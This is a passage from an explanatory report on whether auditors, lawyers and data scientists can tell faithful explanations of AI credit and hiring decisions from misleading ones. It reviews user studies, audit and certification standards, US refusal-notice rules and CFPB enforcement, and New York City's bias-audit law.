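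### Explanations that mislead their readers

Unlike Levy's participants, the 80 crowdworkers in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) had to decide what to believe. Each judged whether 20 claims were true. The claims came from a collection that people had written to be hard to check. Some participants had no help, some read passages from Wikipedia, and some read an explanation from an early version of ChatGPT, which gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

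Explanations raised overall accuracy from 59% to 74%. But when the explanation was wrong, its readers judged only 35% of the claims correctly, compared with 49% for people who had no help on the same claims and 54% for people who had Wikipedia passages. Participants spent about as long on wrong explanations as on correct ones. Many said afterwards that the explanation had looked convincing, or that they knew nothing about the subject and had trusted it.

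Si and colleagues also tried showing two explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. People relied less on wrong explanations as a result, but were no more accurate overall than those who read the Wikipedia passages.

These explanations were false about the world rather than unfaithful to a model. False explanations should be easier to catch than unfaithful ones, because a reader may already know a fact such as how many moons Neptune has, or can look it up, but can't look up why a model refused a loan.

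*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) comes closer to testing unfaithful explanations, with an experiment in which 1,150 online participants learned to predict an image classifier's decisions. Some saw explanations during training that carried no information about the classifier, and they later predicted its decisions less well than participants who had seen no explanations. If participants could recognise irrelevant explanations, they would have ignored them and done about as well as those who saw none.

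### Spotting a biased model

An auditor looking for discrimination has a more specific task, and several recent experiments resemble it. For *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam, which US lawyers take before they can practise. The model ignores grades and predicts that Black men will fail and everyone else will pass. Because most candidates passed, it is right 93.7% of the time, but predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time.

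Each of the 83 participants judged eight candidates. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a few facts about where the model came from. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw all of that plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. All of it was accurate, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender.

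The group with the most material agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. It also trusted the model more than the group with the least material did. In the group with the least material, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either of the other groups. Three of the 83 people gave a partly correct account of what drove the predictions, and none gave a fully correct one.

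It was nearly impossible for participants to establish a rule, because eight predictions are too few and Correll and colleagues deliberately withheld the measures of each input's importance that would have revealed it. A competent auditor would have asked for those measures. But participants with more material were also less likely to say that something was missing, so a long explanation file may discourage auditors from making the request they most need to make. The evidence on perceived fairness is weaker than the evidence on trust, since only one of the four fairness ratings, the one about race, differed significantly between the groups.

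In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) did show people the relevant numbers. Their 818 participants, mostly non-experts, looked at explanations from a loan model that favoured men. One of the seven scenarios compared a man and a woman who were identical in every other input, and only one of them got the loan. For the main comparison, 438 of the participants each saw one of six common displays.

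| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME bar chart | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 table of contributions | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Graphs of the output as one input varies | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors if-then rules | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People understood the model much better when the display stated how much each input counted. They also saw more bias, and those who saw more bias trusted the model less. This is the most encouraging result for non-specialist auditors, because it suggests that untrained readers can notice discrimination when an explanation lists sex with a large weight. The result doesn't show that they would notice discrimination if the explanation left sex out, since none of the displays was meant to deceive.

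The graphs of how the output changes as one input varies gave the second-lowest comprehension and the highest trust. These graphs come from the kind of test that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend over attributions, but people read attributions more easily. Trust also rose a little when Kaufman and colleagues altered only the display to make the same biased model look less biased, even though comprehension stayed high.

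Readers are also poor judges of their own understanding. In this study, the correlation between how well people thought they understood the model and how well they actually understood it was only 0.33, so one accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024), which reports two studies in healthcare, found a similar gap. Participants felt they understood one kind of explanation, presented as text, better than SHAP charts, but there was no evidence that they were better at recognising what that kind of explanation means. An auditor's feeling that they understood an explanation is therefore weak evidence that they did.

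*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) reports a small experiment on hate-speech detection in which people were better at identifying biased predictions when the display showed only how much each word mattered, not whether it pushed the prediction up or down. A reader looking for bias mainly needs to see that a word such as the name of a religion had a large effect.

Another approach is to tell people about the bias directly. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) had 48 non-experts decide on parole for invented prisoners. Participants' decisions were less biased by sex and ethnicity when they saw recommendations with a display describing the model's ethnic bias than when they decided alone. But the display was only marginally better than the same balanced recommendations without it, so the recommendations may account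 for most of the improvement. The bias figures were also randomly generated and described no real model. Participants had no way to discover this, just as an auditor without access to a company's model cannot check the company's statement about its bias.

### Laboratory readers and working auditors

None of these studies recruited working auditors. Most used online participants who were paid a modest fee and worked in a single sitting on a subject outside their job. Auditors expect the people they audit to present things favourably, and they need evidence for any finding they sign. Both could make them harder to persuade than Si's crowdworkers or Correll's participants, but would probably help less with Levy's questions, where nobody had an incentive to mislead and extra time made no difference.

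The easy material could bias the results in either direction. Levy and colleagues chose simple arithmetic so that participants could concentrate on the causal links. A reasoning text about a loan may be hundreds of sentences long, which should make those links harder to trace. But an auditor who has read thousands of credit files knows which facts usually matter, and no one in these experiments had comparable knowledge.

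A more important limit is that participants could only read. Levy and colleagues made their answer key by deleting sentences and rerunning the model. Anyone who could do the same for the four options, with the same settings, would get every question right without understanding the text. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of what the same people could find out by testing.

### Do specialists read better?

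There is much more evidence that non-specialists read explanations badly than that machine-learning specialists read them better. Companies and regulators would need the second kind of evidence to justify leaving the auditing to specialists.

In the best-known study of specialists, *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) first watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use either SHAP or a generalized additive model, a readable type of model that adds up a separate effect for each input. The researchers had planted six problems in the data. For example, they changed the recorded age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made predicted income jump at that age. Four of the 11 participants noticed. One saw the jump, couldn't explain it, and decided it made sense because the chart showed it so clearly. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six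 problems, yet rated their confidence in their understanding at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they were not significantly more likely to voice suspicions about it or to rate it less ready for use. Only 5.6% of participants could accurately say what the score meant on a chart explaining a single prediction, and more than half didn't understand the score at all.

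The same survey is also the main evidence that specialist experience helps. People who had used machine learning for longer, or used it more in their daily work, read the charts more accurately. Experience and other background factors together explained about 27% of the variation in accuracy. More experienced participants were also more cautious about deploying the model, which is desirable in an auditor.

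However, Kaur and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance. It compares data scientists with each other, since the survey excluded people with little or no machine-learning experience. The survey measured accuracy with four questions about what a chart showed, such as which input ranked third. Someone could answer all four correctly without knowing whether the chart is faithful to the model. Participants with the generalized additive model both read their charts more accurately than those with SHAP and were more sceptical of the model when the labels were wrong.

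Kaur later took part in a more direct comparison. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) gave 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists the passenger list of the *Titanic*, a model that predicted who survived, and a set of SHAP charts. On ten questions about the model and its explanations, the novices got 80.9% right and the experts 74.2%. With so few people and such varied scores, the difference could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't support the view that experts read explanations better.

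The interviews suggest why the experts had no advantage. Novices studied every chart and treated SHAP as the truth about the model. Experts looked closely at one chart, skimmed the rest, and relied on their own hypotheses. They were more sceptical, but often for the wrong reason. Several blamed SHAP for oddities that came from the data or the model, and only two told these causes apart correctly. Many experts, however, ignored the charts and wrote their own code to check a suspicion. This is probably the real advantage of expertise, but a reading test doesn't measure it.

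Even the novices in this study had some training in machine learning, and most participants had graduate degrees, so they were unlike non-specialists such as lawyers or accountants. Naqvi and colleagues also found that expertise is hard to establish remotely. In a first round of recruitment, 400 people scored highly on a test of AI knowledge, but the researchers found through interviews that most knew much less than expected from their scores and were using generative AI during the study. Online surveys that rely on self-reported experience, as Kaur's did, could have a similar problem.

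Other comparisons of experts and non-experts provide little evidence. The review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a 36-person study of software that builds models automatically, in which only machine-learning experts gained a better understanding of the learning process. This favours specialists, but understanding how software trains a model differs from judging an explanation. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) recruited ten novices and ten experts, but aimed to measure usability and satisfaction. Only 22 of Kaufman's 818 participants described themselves as experts.

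Levy and colleagues argue that expertise wouldn't help with reasoning text, because none of their participants did well. Their data can't establish this, because they compared participants by academic degree and familiarity with AI but had no group of machine-learning researchers. None of the studies here asked untrained readers and machine-learning specialists to tell faithful from unfaithful explanations in the same set, so we don't know whether the two groups differ in this ability, or by how much.

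What readers try to check may matter as much as training. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) studied explanations that language models wrote for people whose requests a rule system had denied. In one example, a family applying for public housing in the United States has assets over the limit and owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies it. The explanation is true but mentions only the assets, so if the family brings them under the limit and reapplies, it will be refused again because of the home.

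Arunkumar asked other language models whether the reasons in such explanations were correct, and they approved nearly all of them. A strong model did detect the failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. Nobody has yet run this comparison with human readers, but a benefits lawyer would know how to ask the second question.

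## What auditors know and what their qualifications require

There is little research on working auditors. The closest evidence comes from small interview studies of lawyers and finance staff, and from an article in which audit consultants describe the job. Professional standards and certificates set out what an AI auditor has to know.

### Lawyers shown credit explanations

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in European data protection law to judge explanations of a bank's credit decisions. They contacted about 30 people and obtained nine usable questionnaires and six interviews of about half an hour each. Most participants were academics. A sample this small can reveal problems but can't show how common they are among lawyers.

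Participants took the role of the bank's in-house legal adviser. Each saw a SHAP chart of how the model treated applicants in general, along with two of three explanations of a single refusal. The three explanations were a SHAP chart for that applicant, two counterfactual examples from a program called DiCE, and two rules from a program called LORE, one that led to the refusal and one that would have led to approval.

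The participants mostly found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. They complained that the general chart contained nothing about the applicant, and one called the individual SHAP chart too difficult. The counterfactual examples did somewhat better. One participant thought they would please a customer, but found them unhelpful for assessing the risk of discrimination. Only four people saw the LORE rules, and their ratings ranged from not at all helpful to very helpful.

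There was no agreement that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. Participants judged compliance largely by whether an explanation would help the applicant exercise legal rights, such as contesting the refusal. Their answers were much the same whether the model had refused a bad risk or wrongly refused a good one.

State and colleagues told participants to assume that the bank's explanations were truthful, so the study didn't test whether lawyers can recognise an unfaithful one. One participant suspected that a SHAP chart was misleading, because moving money from a savings account to a current account shouldn't improve anyone's chance of a loan. But the model may reward such a transfer even if a sensible lender wouldn't, in which case the chart is faithful. The participant's suspicion would be a good reason to run a counterfactual test, but it can't replace the test.

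Participants wanted improvements such as plain language and a written account alongside the charts, which would make an explanation easier to read but not more faithful. The questionnaire responses also showed no concern about a conflict of interest between the bank and its customers, though the interviewees were divided on this. The assumption that explanations are truthful may have encouraged this lack of concern. An auditor who made the same assumption would have little reason to check an explanation.

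### What people in finance ask for

Finance staff have more practical experience of these explanations. In *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 people who had worked with AI systems in the sector. Ten worked at five different banks, five worked at companies that sell AI, and the other five worked at consultancies, development banks and an electronic money company. The sample leaned towards Europe. Two participants combined their main job with internal oversight, but none was an outside auditor or worked for a financial supervisor. The study's evidence about auditors' needs is therefore mostly second-hand.

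| Reader | What participants said this reader needs |
|---|---|
| Customer or other end user | One short reason, such as a balance that is too low |
| Business team in a bank | A written account in familiar terms |
| Customer service staff and financial crime investigators | Results fast enough to meet their deadlines |
| Developers and auditors | Technical detail about the earlier steps in the process |
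| Regulators | Evidence that the company can explain the system |

One data scientist showed SHAP charts to a business team that was used to regression coefficients, the fixed weights in a simple scoring formula. The team couldn't read the charts, so the data scientist converted them into a written account that grouped the factors as linear, inverse or complex. Another participant described using language models to put SHAP's numbers into words.

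Each such translation can introduce an error, because a sentence may misreport a faithful chart. A participant at an AI vendor warned that an explanation written by a language model may have little to do with the actual input, and stressed the need for constant manual checking. An auditor who receives only the text can ask for the numbers behind it. Comparing the two takes care but no knowledge of machine learning, although it can't show whether the numbers match the model.

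Participants required systems to be accurate and compliant before anyone considered cost or speed. They usually used "accurate" to mean that a model made few errors, or that a chatbot's answer came from the source document. A system can meet either standard and still give false reasons for its output. How much anyone checks also depends on what regulators ask. An executive at an AI vendor in a weakly regulated market reported getting few questions about how the model worked.

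### How internal auditors describe the task

In *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, Damen, Wiersma and two colleagues describe the work from inside the profession. All four are consultants at the Amsterdam office of Protiviti, which sells internal audit services, so the article is informed opinion from people with a commercial interest, not a survey of auditors. They acknowledge that the AI Act doesn't require companies to involve internal auditors, that programming is not a core skill for auditors, and that proficiency varies a lot.

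Damen and colleagues want the auditor to check first whether the company has any way to explain individual results. If it doesn't, the auditor should report a flaw in the system's design. If it does, the auditor should assess whether the explanations suit their purpose and whether the users understand them. In a company without a separate risk department to challenge the model, auditors may have to apply an explanation method themselves, and Damen and colleagues think they will probably need outside help.

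They also suggest that auditors add their own explanation method to a system that already has one, to test whether it works. This is a weak test of faithfulness because, as they note, different methods can explain the same model differently. If the company's LIME chart and the auditor's SHAP chart disagree, the auditor still doesn't know which to believe. If the charts agree, both may have missed the same joint effect.

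The article's example is a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. For one application, a LIME chart lists a low current account balance and the applicant's youth as the main reasons for predicting a default. Damen and colleagues use the chart to show what LIME can reveal, but they don't describe changing the applicant's age and rerunning the model, which would have tested the claim about age directly.

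They also advise auditors to consider explanations together with the model's performance, which is closer to ordinary audit work. Their model classified 148 of 200 test loans correctly, but rating every loan good would have been correct for 165. An accountant could calculate this from the results table without knowing how the model works. A lender might still prefer the model, since only 14 of the 141 loans it rated good went bad, compared with 35 of all 200.

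For more general guidance, Damen and colleagues turn to the AI auditing framework of the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body. By their account, it encourages auditors to check whether users get meaningful explanations, and whether the company has documented its explanation method and uses it appropriately. An auditor can do most of this by reading files and interviewing staff. Damen and colleagues add that explanations should be accurate, but give no procedure for checking this.

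### What standards and certificates require

BSI, the British standards body, which itself sells AI audits, reports growing demand for transparency about AI. It believes large accountancy firms, including the Big Four, are launching their own AI audit programmes in response.

The most detailed rules on who may do such work are in ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025). It applies to organisations that certify AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures a company uses to control its AI. NABCB, India's accreditation board for certification bodies, reproduces the standard's requirements clause by clause in its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026).

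An auditor needs a university-level education and four years' work in information technology or data protection, with at least one year related to AI. They also need at least 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems, and some supervised audit experience. A data protection lawyer who has spent a year on AI projects could meet these conditions. Every auditor must understand basic AI concepts, but only the team as a whole has to know about algorithms, data science and machine learning. During a transition period that runs into 2027, the team leader can qualify with experience of information security audits instead of AI audits.

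None of the competence clauses requires anyone to be able to test an explanation. The closest one requires the team to be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the relevant part of the management system. If a lender's refusal notices turned out to give false reasons, a team following this clause would probably look for a missing control, such as a review of notices before they go out. It wouldn't have to work out the true reasons for any refusal.

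The access rules are stricter than the competence rules. Before the audit, the company must declare any material it can't make available, which may include source code and raw data. If the certification body can't do an adequate audit without that material, it must postpone the audit until the company grants access. An audit team could therefore have everything it needs to test whether explanations are faithful, yet not be required to test them.

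The resulting certificate covers the management system and gives no right to label a product or service as certified. Under the general rules for certification bodies, which NABCB prints alongside the AI clauses, a certification audit is also not a legal compliance audit. A lender can't properly offer its certificate as evidence that its refusal notices are accurate.

ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification on making AI systems explainable, includes objectives for auditors (ISO, 2025). The competence clauses of ISO/IEC 42006 do not refer to it, although they refer to several other documents on subjects such as bias and data quality.

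ISACA, the IT auditors' association, offers individuals a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA). According to ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?*, the exam has 90 questions, 46% of them on AI operations. That part covers seven topics, one of which is techniques for testing AI systems, so about six questions would be on testing if the topics had equal weight. ISACA also lists 23 tasks that candidates should be able to perform. Most involve evaluating policies, programmes and controls, and none mentions explanations. A testing question could still involve an explanation, but the certificate doesn't show that its holder has ever tested whether an explanation is faithful.

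When ISACA launched the certificate, it was open to people who already held a recognised qualification in information systems auditing, internal auditing or public accountancy. ISACA has since changed the entry conditions, but the original ones suggest that it designed the certificate to add AI to auditors' existing skills rather than to train data scientists as auditors.

Article 70 of the AI Act requires national supervisory authorities to have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI technologies and expertise in areas such as data protection and fundamental rights. This is a broader and higher standard than a year of AI-related work, but it doesn't mention testing explanations either.

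Checking processes is reasonable because an auditor can examine only a few of a lender's decisions, whereas a well-run procedure for testing notices protects every applicant. One of the lawyers whom State and colleagues interviewed similarly put an efficient procedure ahead of whether anyone could understand the rules. Financial auditors also rely on a company's controls, but their standards require them to test significant figures directly even when those controls look sound, for example by asking a bank to confirm a balance. The AI standards and certificates described here contain no equivalent requirement for explanations.

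### How financial auditors use experts

Financial auditors often need expertise they don't have. For example, a company's accounts may include a pension liability that depends on how long its former employees will live, and few accountants can calculate it. The auditor can hire an actuary under the rules in International Standard on Auditing 620.

The auditor remains solely responsible for the audit opinion, and in a clean report can't mention the expert unless the law requires it. Before relying on the actuary, the auditor has to assess whether the actuary is competent and objective, and understand enough about actuarial work to define the task and judge the result. Afterwards, the auditor checks whether the findings are reasonable and fit the other evidence, whether the main assumptions and methods make sense, and whether the data were complete and accurate. In the pension case, the auditor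 could compare the list of employees with the payroll and the assumed interest rate with current bond yields, but doesn't have to repeat the actuary's calculation.

A different standard applies when the expert works for the company under audit. The auditor must again consider the expert's competence and objectivity, and whether the work is suitable as evidence. AI audits more often involve this kind of expert, since an internal auditor who wants to know why a model refused someone will usually ask the team that built it.

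Similar principles apply outside financial accounts. Damen and colleagues suggest that auditors of AI systems follow ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on matters other than historical financial information. It allows for either reasonable or limited assurance, with reasonable assurance requiring more evidence. The person in charge can use experts, but must understand the subject well enough to accept responsibility for the conclusion.

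These rules are harder to apply to AI explanations because experts in testing explanations have no settled methods. ISA 620 advises auditors to consider whether an expert's methods are generally accepted in the field. Actuaries have professional exams, technical standards and published mortality tables, and their estimates can eventually be checked against the pensions a company pays. Researchers who test explanations have nothing comparable. Two competent researchers could study the same refusal, one using comprehensiveness and the other sufficiency, and recommend different reasons for the notice.

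### A competent team and the person who signs

In the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006, ISO (2025) noted that one person may not have all the skills needed to certify an AI management system, and that certification bodies typically appoint a group whose members together have them. On this argument, a lawyer doesn't need to be able to test an explanation if a colleague can. The work divides well this way, since interpreting a refusal notice is a legal task and testing the model is a technical one.

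The objection is that someone has to turn the specialist's results into a verdict, and if the lead auditor can't judge those results, the specialist has in effect made the decision. ISO/IEC 42006 partly addresses this by separating two roles. The person who grants the certificate can have fairly general knowledge, provided that someone else with the required technical background has reviewed the audit report. The person granting it must still be competent to evaluate the audit's results and recommendations. This arrangement protects against a weak audit, but it can't ensure that anyone has tested an explanation, because the reviewer isn't required to know how to do that either.

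Under ISA 620's workable standard, a lead auditor needs to know enough to set the expert's task and to notice when the answer doesn't address it. If the objection meant that lead auditors had to know as much as their experts, it would go too far, because no accountant could then sign off a pension liability. For explanations, lead auditors need to know that a convincing explanation may be unfaithful, that faithfulness metrics can disagree, and that the choice of comparison group can change the reasons given. A lead auditor who knows this will ask which metric produced a good score and what another would have shown, where one who doesn't will probably accept the score.

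That much could probably be taught in a few days to someone who has never trained a model, so the most obvious gap in the current standards and certificates is that they leave out this topic, rather than that they don't require a degree. Finding the right expert may be harder, since the studies by Naqvi and Kaur suggest that neither a high test score nor a data science job is a reliable sign of skill. A lead auditor could instead ask candidates to show an explanation they had tested by running the model and to describe a case in which it failed.

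## The record of explanation and audit rules in force

Certificates for AI auditors are new, but US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit for about fifty years, and New York City has required bias audits of some hiring software since 2023. These rules have been in force long enough for us to ask whether anyone has caught a false explanation, and how. In the best-documented cases, emails and contradictory records revealed the false explanation, rather than tests of a model.

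### Fifty years of refusal notices

Congress created the duty to give reasons in 1976, when it amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the notices were meant to deter discrimination and to help applicants correct errors or improve their finances. The notices can deter discrimination only if someone can tell when a stated reason is false.

The duty covers refusals of credit and some unfavourable changes to existing accounts. The rules discourage lenders from giving more than four reasons, or five if one of them is the number of inquiries. They include a list of sample reasons, such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study by the non-profit FinRegLab with researchers at Stanford, reports that lenders like the list because using it reduces legal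 uncertainty and reveals little to competitors, and because applicants understand the sample reasons more easily than the names of a model's inputs.

The list also adds a step for an auditor to check, because the lender has to identify the inputs that drove the score and then match them to phrases an applicant will understand. When a model has thousands of inputs, the matching can turn a faithful attribution into a misleading notice. An auditor who tests only the model will also miss reasons that come from outside it, such as a rule that automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy on file, whatever their score.

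The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued two circulars on these notices. The first, in May 2022, said that creditors owe applicants accurate reasons even when a complex algorithm makes the decision. Blattner and colleagues report that it also told lenders to validate the accuracy of post-hoc explanations but didn't specify a method. The second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), said that creditors may not rely on the sample list when its reasons don't accurately and specifically describe why they turned the applicant down.

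The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents listed in CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. Lenders must still give accurate reasons, because the statute and Regulation B require it. But auditors lost the document they would most naturally have cited to a lender that had never validated its explanation method.

In April 2026, the bureau published a final rule that removed the effects test from Regulation B. Under that test, a lending practice could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if nobody intended the harm. Lenders still cannot treat applicants differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, and they must still send notices.

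This change probably makes the accuracy of notices more important. Under the effects test, an examiner could start a case from approval statistics without knowing why the lender had refused any particular person. A case about different treatment depends much more on the reason for the refusal, which the lender states in the notice.

The bureau may have since restored some of its guidance. In the trade article *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, Liput (2026) reports that the bureau issued Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026, telling lenders that they must give specific and accurate reasons even when they use complex algorithms. However, at the start of December 2026, neither the CFPB newsroom nor the publication log in the CFPB's *Recent updates* listed the circular. This isn't conclusive, because the log may not cover circulars.

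The article's description of Circular 2026-03 closely matches the 2022 circular, which was also number 3 of its year and also appeared in May. In 2025 the bureau even withdrew the circular that had set up the system of circulars. The article probably describes the 2022 circular under a new number and date, so an auditor shouldn't cite Circular 2026-03 without a copy from the bureau.

### What examiners have found

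The most relevant published examinations concern car loans. CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) describes lenders whose scoring models in some cases used more than a thousand inputs. Examiners found that these lenders had not validated that their process for selecting reasons produced accurate results, and directed them to test it. The lenders revised their policies and submitted validation reports, which the examiners were still reviewing when the bureau published.

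The bureau's examiners found that a check was missing, but the bureau did not report that any applicant had received a false reason. Someone with no training in machine learning can find a missing check by asking for the validation report. Judging the report is harder, because the lender will have chosen the faithfulness metric and the comparison group. The bureau had recruited data scientists and software engineers to work with its examiners and lawyers on such questions.

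Examiners did much more computing of their own at credit card lenders. After finding that Black and Hispanic applicants had disproportionately negative outcomes, they used open-source software to build alternative versions of the lenders' models. For most models, they found an alternative that appeared to reduce the disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well. The bureau had the skill and access to rebuild a lender's model, but its account of the car lenders mentions no test of whether individual notices were true. The credit card work also rested largely on unequal effects, which Regulation B no longer covers.

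The clearest finding of false reasons concerned decisions by people. In November 2023, the bureau fined Citibank $24.5 million for discriminating against credit card applicants whose surnames suggested Armenian descent. It found that employees had given some of these applicants false reasons for turning them down. The order quotes an email in which an employee asked a colleague for reasons to use, which an investigator can understand without any knowledge of statistics.

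The Vienna court in CK's phone contract case also had a contradiction to work with, because the agency had sent her a good score but a bad one was behind the refusal. Lawyers and auditors are good at finding such conflicts. But when a lender's software ranks factors badly and puts the wrong two reasons in the notice, there is no incriminating email to find, and the notice may agree with every other document in the file.

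The CFPB now has far fewer opportunities to find either kind of falsehood. Hosie, Johnson and Yarows (2026), in *Consumer Financial Services Bites of the Month*, cite a press report that the bureau expected to conduct fewer than 70 examinations in 2026, all virtual. From 2020 to 2024, it had averaged more than 600 supervisory events a year. However, the bureau wrote in its performance report for fiscal 2025 that it was checking compliance with the notice rules as part of its work on "debanking", the closing or refusal of accounts for improper reasons.

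### Whether commercial tools name the right reasons

Many lenders buy or adapt software to identify their reasons for refusing a loan. Blattner and colleagues ran the main independent test of such tools, which they describe as the only public evaluation they knew of in the context of consumer lending rules. Seven technology companies took part, including Fiddler, H2O.ai and Zest AI, and the researchers also tested open-source methods such as SHAP and LIME. The funders included JPMorgan Chase and a Mastercard philanthropic centre.

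The researchers used a leading credit bureau's records for a representative sample of US consumers between 2009 and 2017. They built four scoring models, ranging from a logistic regression to a neural network that used hundreds of inputs. Four of the companies also contributed their own models. In the test of refusal notices, each tool had to name the inputs that drove the model's prediction for individual applicants the model had rejected.

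Because nobody knew the true reasons, the researchers tested the tools' answers in two indirect ways. They looked for applicants who resembled the rejected person on the named inputs and checked whether the model rejected them too. They also changed the named inputs in the applicant's favour and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. For comparison, they did the same with inputs picked at random and with inputs closely correlated with the named ones. The first test resembles sufficiency, because it holds the named inputs roughly constant while everything else varies, and the second resembles comprehensiveness.

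Some tools did well on both tests, for simple and complex models alike. Others did no better than the correlated inputs, or even the random ones. A lender could therefore have bought a commercial product, or used a respected open-source method, and sent out reasons that reflected the model no better than randomly chosen ones. The gap between the best and worst tools was wider for complex models.

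All the successful tools used a version of SHAP and picked the inputs that raised the predicted risk most. The weaker tools either used a version of LIME or used SHAP to pick the inputs that changed the predicted risk most in either direction. The weaker tools performed well on simple models but poorly on complex ones.

Suppose late payments add 0.5 to an applicant's risk score, high card balances add 0.4, and a long employment record subtracts 0.9. A tool that ignores the sign and ranks contributions by size will list employment first, although it was the strongest point in the applicant's favour. The SHAP values may still be correct, and a vendor could truthfully say that the product uses SHAP. An auditor can catch this error by asking for the signed numbers behind a few notices and checking that every stated reason counted against the applicant.

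Agreement between two explanation tools does not establish that either is faithful. Blattner and colleagues found that tools with high fidelity, their word for faithfulness, named many of the same inputs. But in the tests of refusal notices, low-fidelity tools also tended to fail in the same way, so two of them could agree on the wrong reasons. (Across the whole study, low-fidelity tools were more likely to give inconsistent answers.) There was little overlap between the inputs named by good tools and those named by bad ones. An auditor who compares a lender's tool with a second one therefore needs evidence that the second one works.

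Most of the disagreement among the good tools on complex models disappeared when the researchers grouped related inputs. One tool might name mortgage payments 30 days late and another might name payments 60 days late, but both would support the same statement about mortgage delinquency. This gives some support to the broad phrases on the sample list, if the lender groups the inputs sensibly.

In the same study, companies had to suggest changes that could plausibly get a rejected applicant approved within a year. For complex models, these changes often didn't reverse the decision unless they were very numerous or impractically large, because each of the hundreds of inputs had only a small effect. So if an auditor improves one stated factor and the applicant is still refused, the stated reason may still be true. Improving a whole group of related inputs is a fairer test.

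The researchers could say only that some tools did better than others and better than the benchmarks, not that any tool names the right reasons. The credit bureau required them to hide the descriptions of certain inputs from the companies, so they couldn't test how well lenders translate inputs into the phrases that applicants read, and no one tested a finished notice. The report also masks which company produced which result, so a lender can't use it to choose a vendor and an auditor can't look up the lender's tool.

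### Model-risk rules for banks

Bank supervisors expect a bank to control the risk that its models are wrong or that staff misuse them, whether or not the law entitles anyone to an explanation. In guidance issued in 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, said they wanted people who had not built a model, but who understood it well enough, to challenge its assumptions and test its results.

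A bank should therefore already have a technical validation report written by someone other than the developers. A non-specialist auditor can check that the report exists, that it covers the method for selecting reasons as well as the accuracy of predictions, and that the bank acted on its criticisms. But model-risk validation usually focuses on whether a model predicts well and keeps doing so, not on whether its explanations are faithful.

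Blattner and colleagues also tested how well the tools could describe changes in a model's behaviour on data from a different period. Some tools could account for a significant part of the change, but others did no better than random inputs. No tool was best at every task. A bank's evidence that its software works for monitoring performance is therefore weak evidence that the same software gives applicants the right reasons.

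US regulators issued new model-risk guidance in April 2026 that leaves out generative AI. A bank that uses a language model to assess loan files or write the reasons for a refusal therefore can't cite this guidance as a standard for testing the model. This gap is a concern because such models often failed to acknowledge planted hints in Young's experiments.

Canada's rule has a wider scope. Guideline E-23, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, will apply to federally regulated banks and insurers from 1 May 2027. It counts AI and machine learning systems as models. The guideline covers how an institution develops, reviews and monitors its models, so it mostly gives auditors a process to inspect.

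### New York's bias audits

New York City chose a duty that is much easier to check. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tools. The law doesn't require them to explain why a tool rejected anyone.

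The audit centers on the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most selected group. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. US employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Any accountant can recalculate the ratio from a list of candidates and outcomes, without having access to the model or understanding how it works.

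Even so, very few audits appeared. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether theirs do. An employer that decides the law doesn't apply publishes nothing, and an outsider can't distinguish it from one that is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". The same freedom may explain the good scores, since an employer with a bad result has a reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply to its tool.

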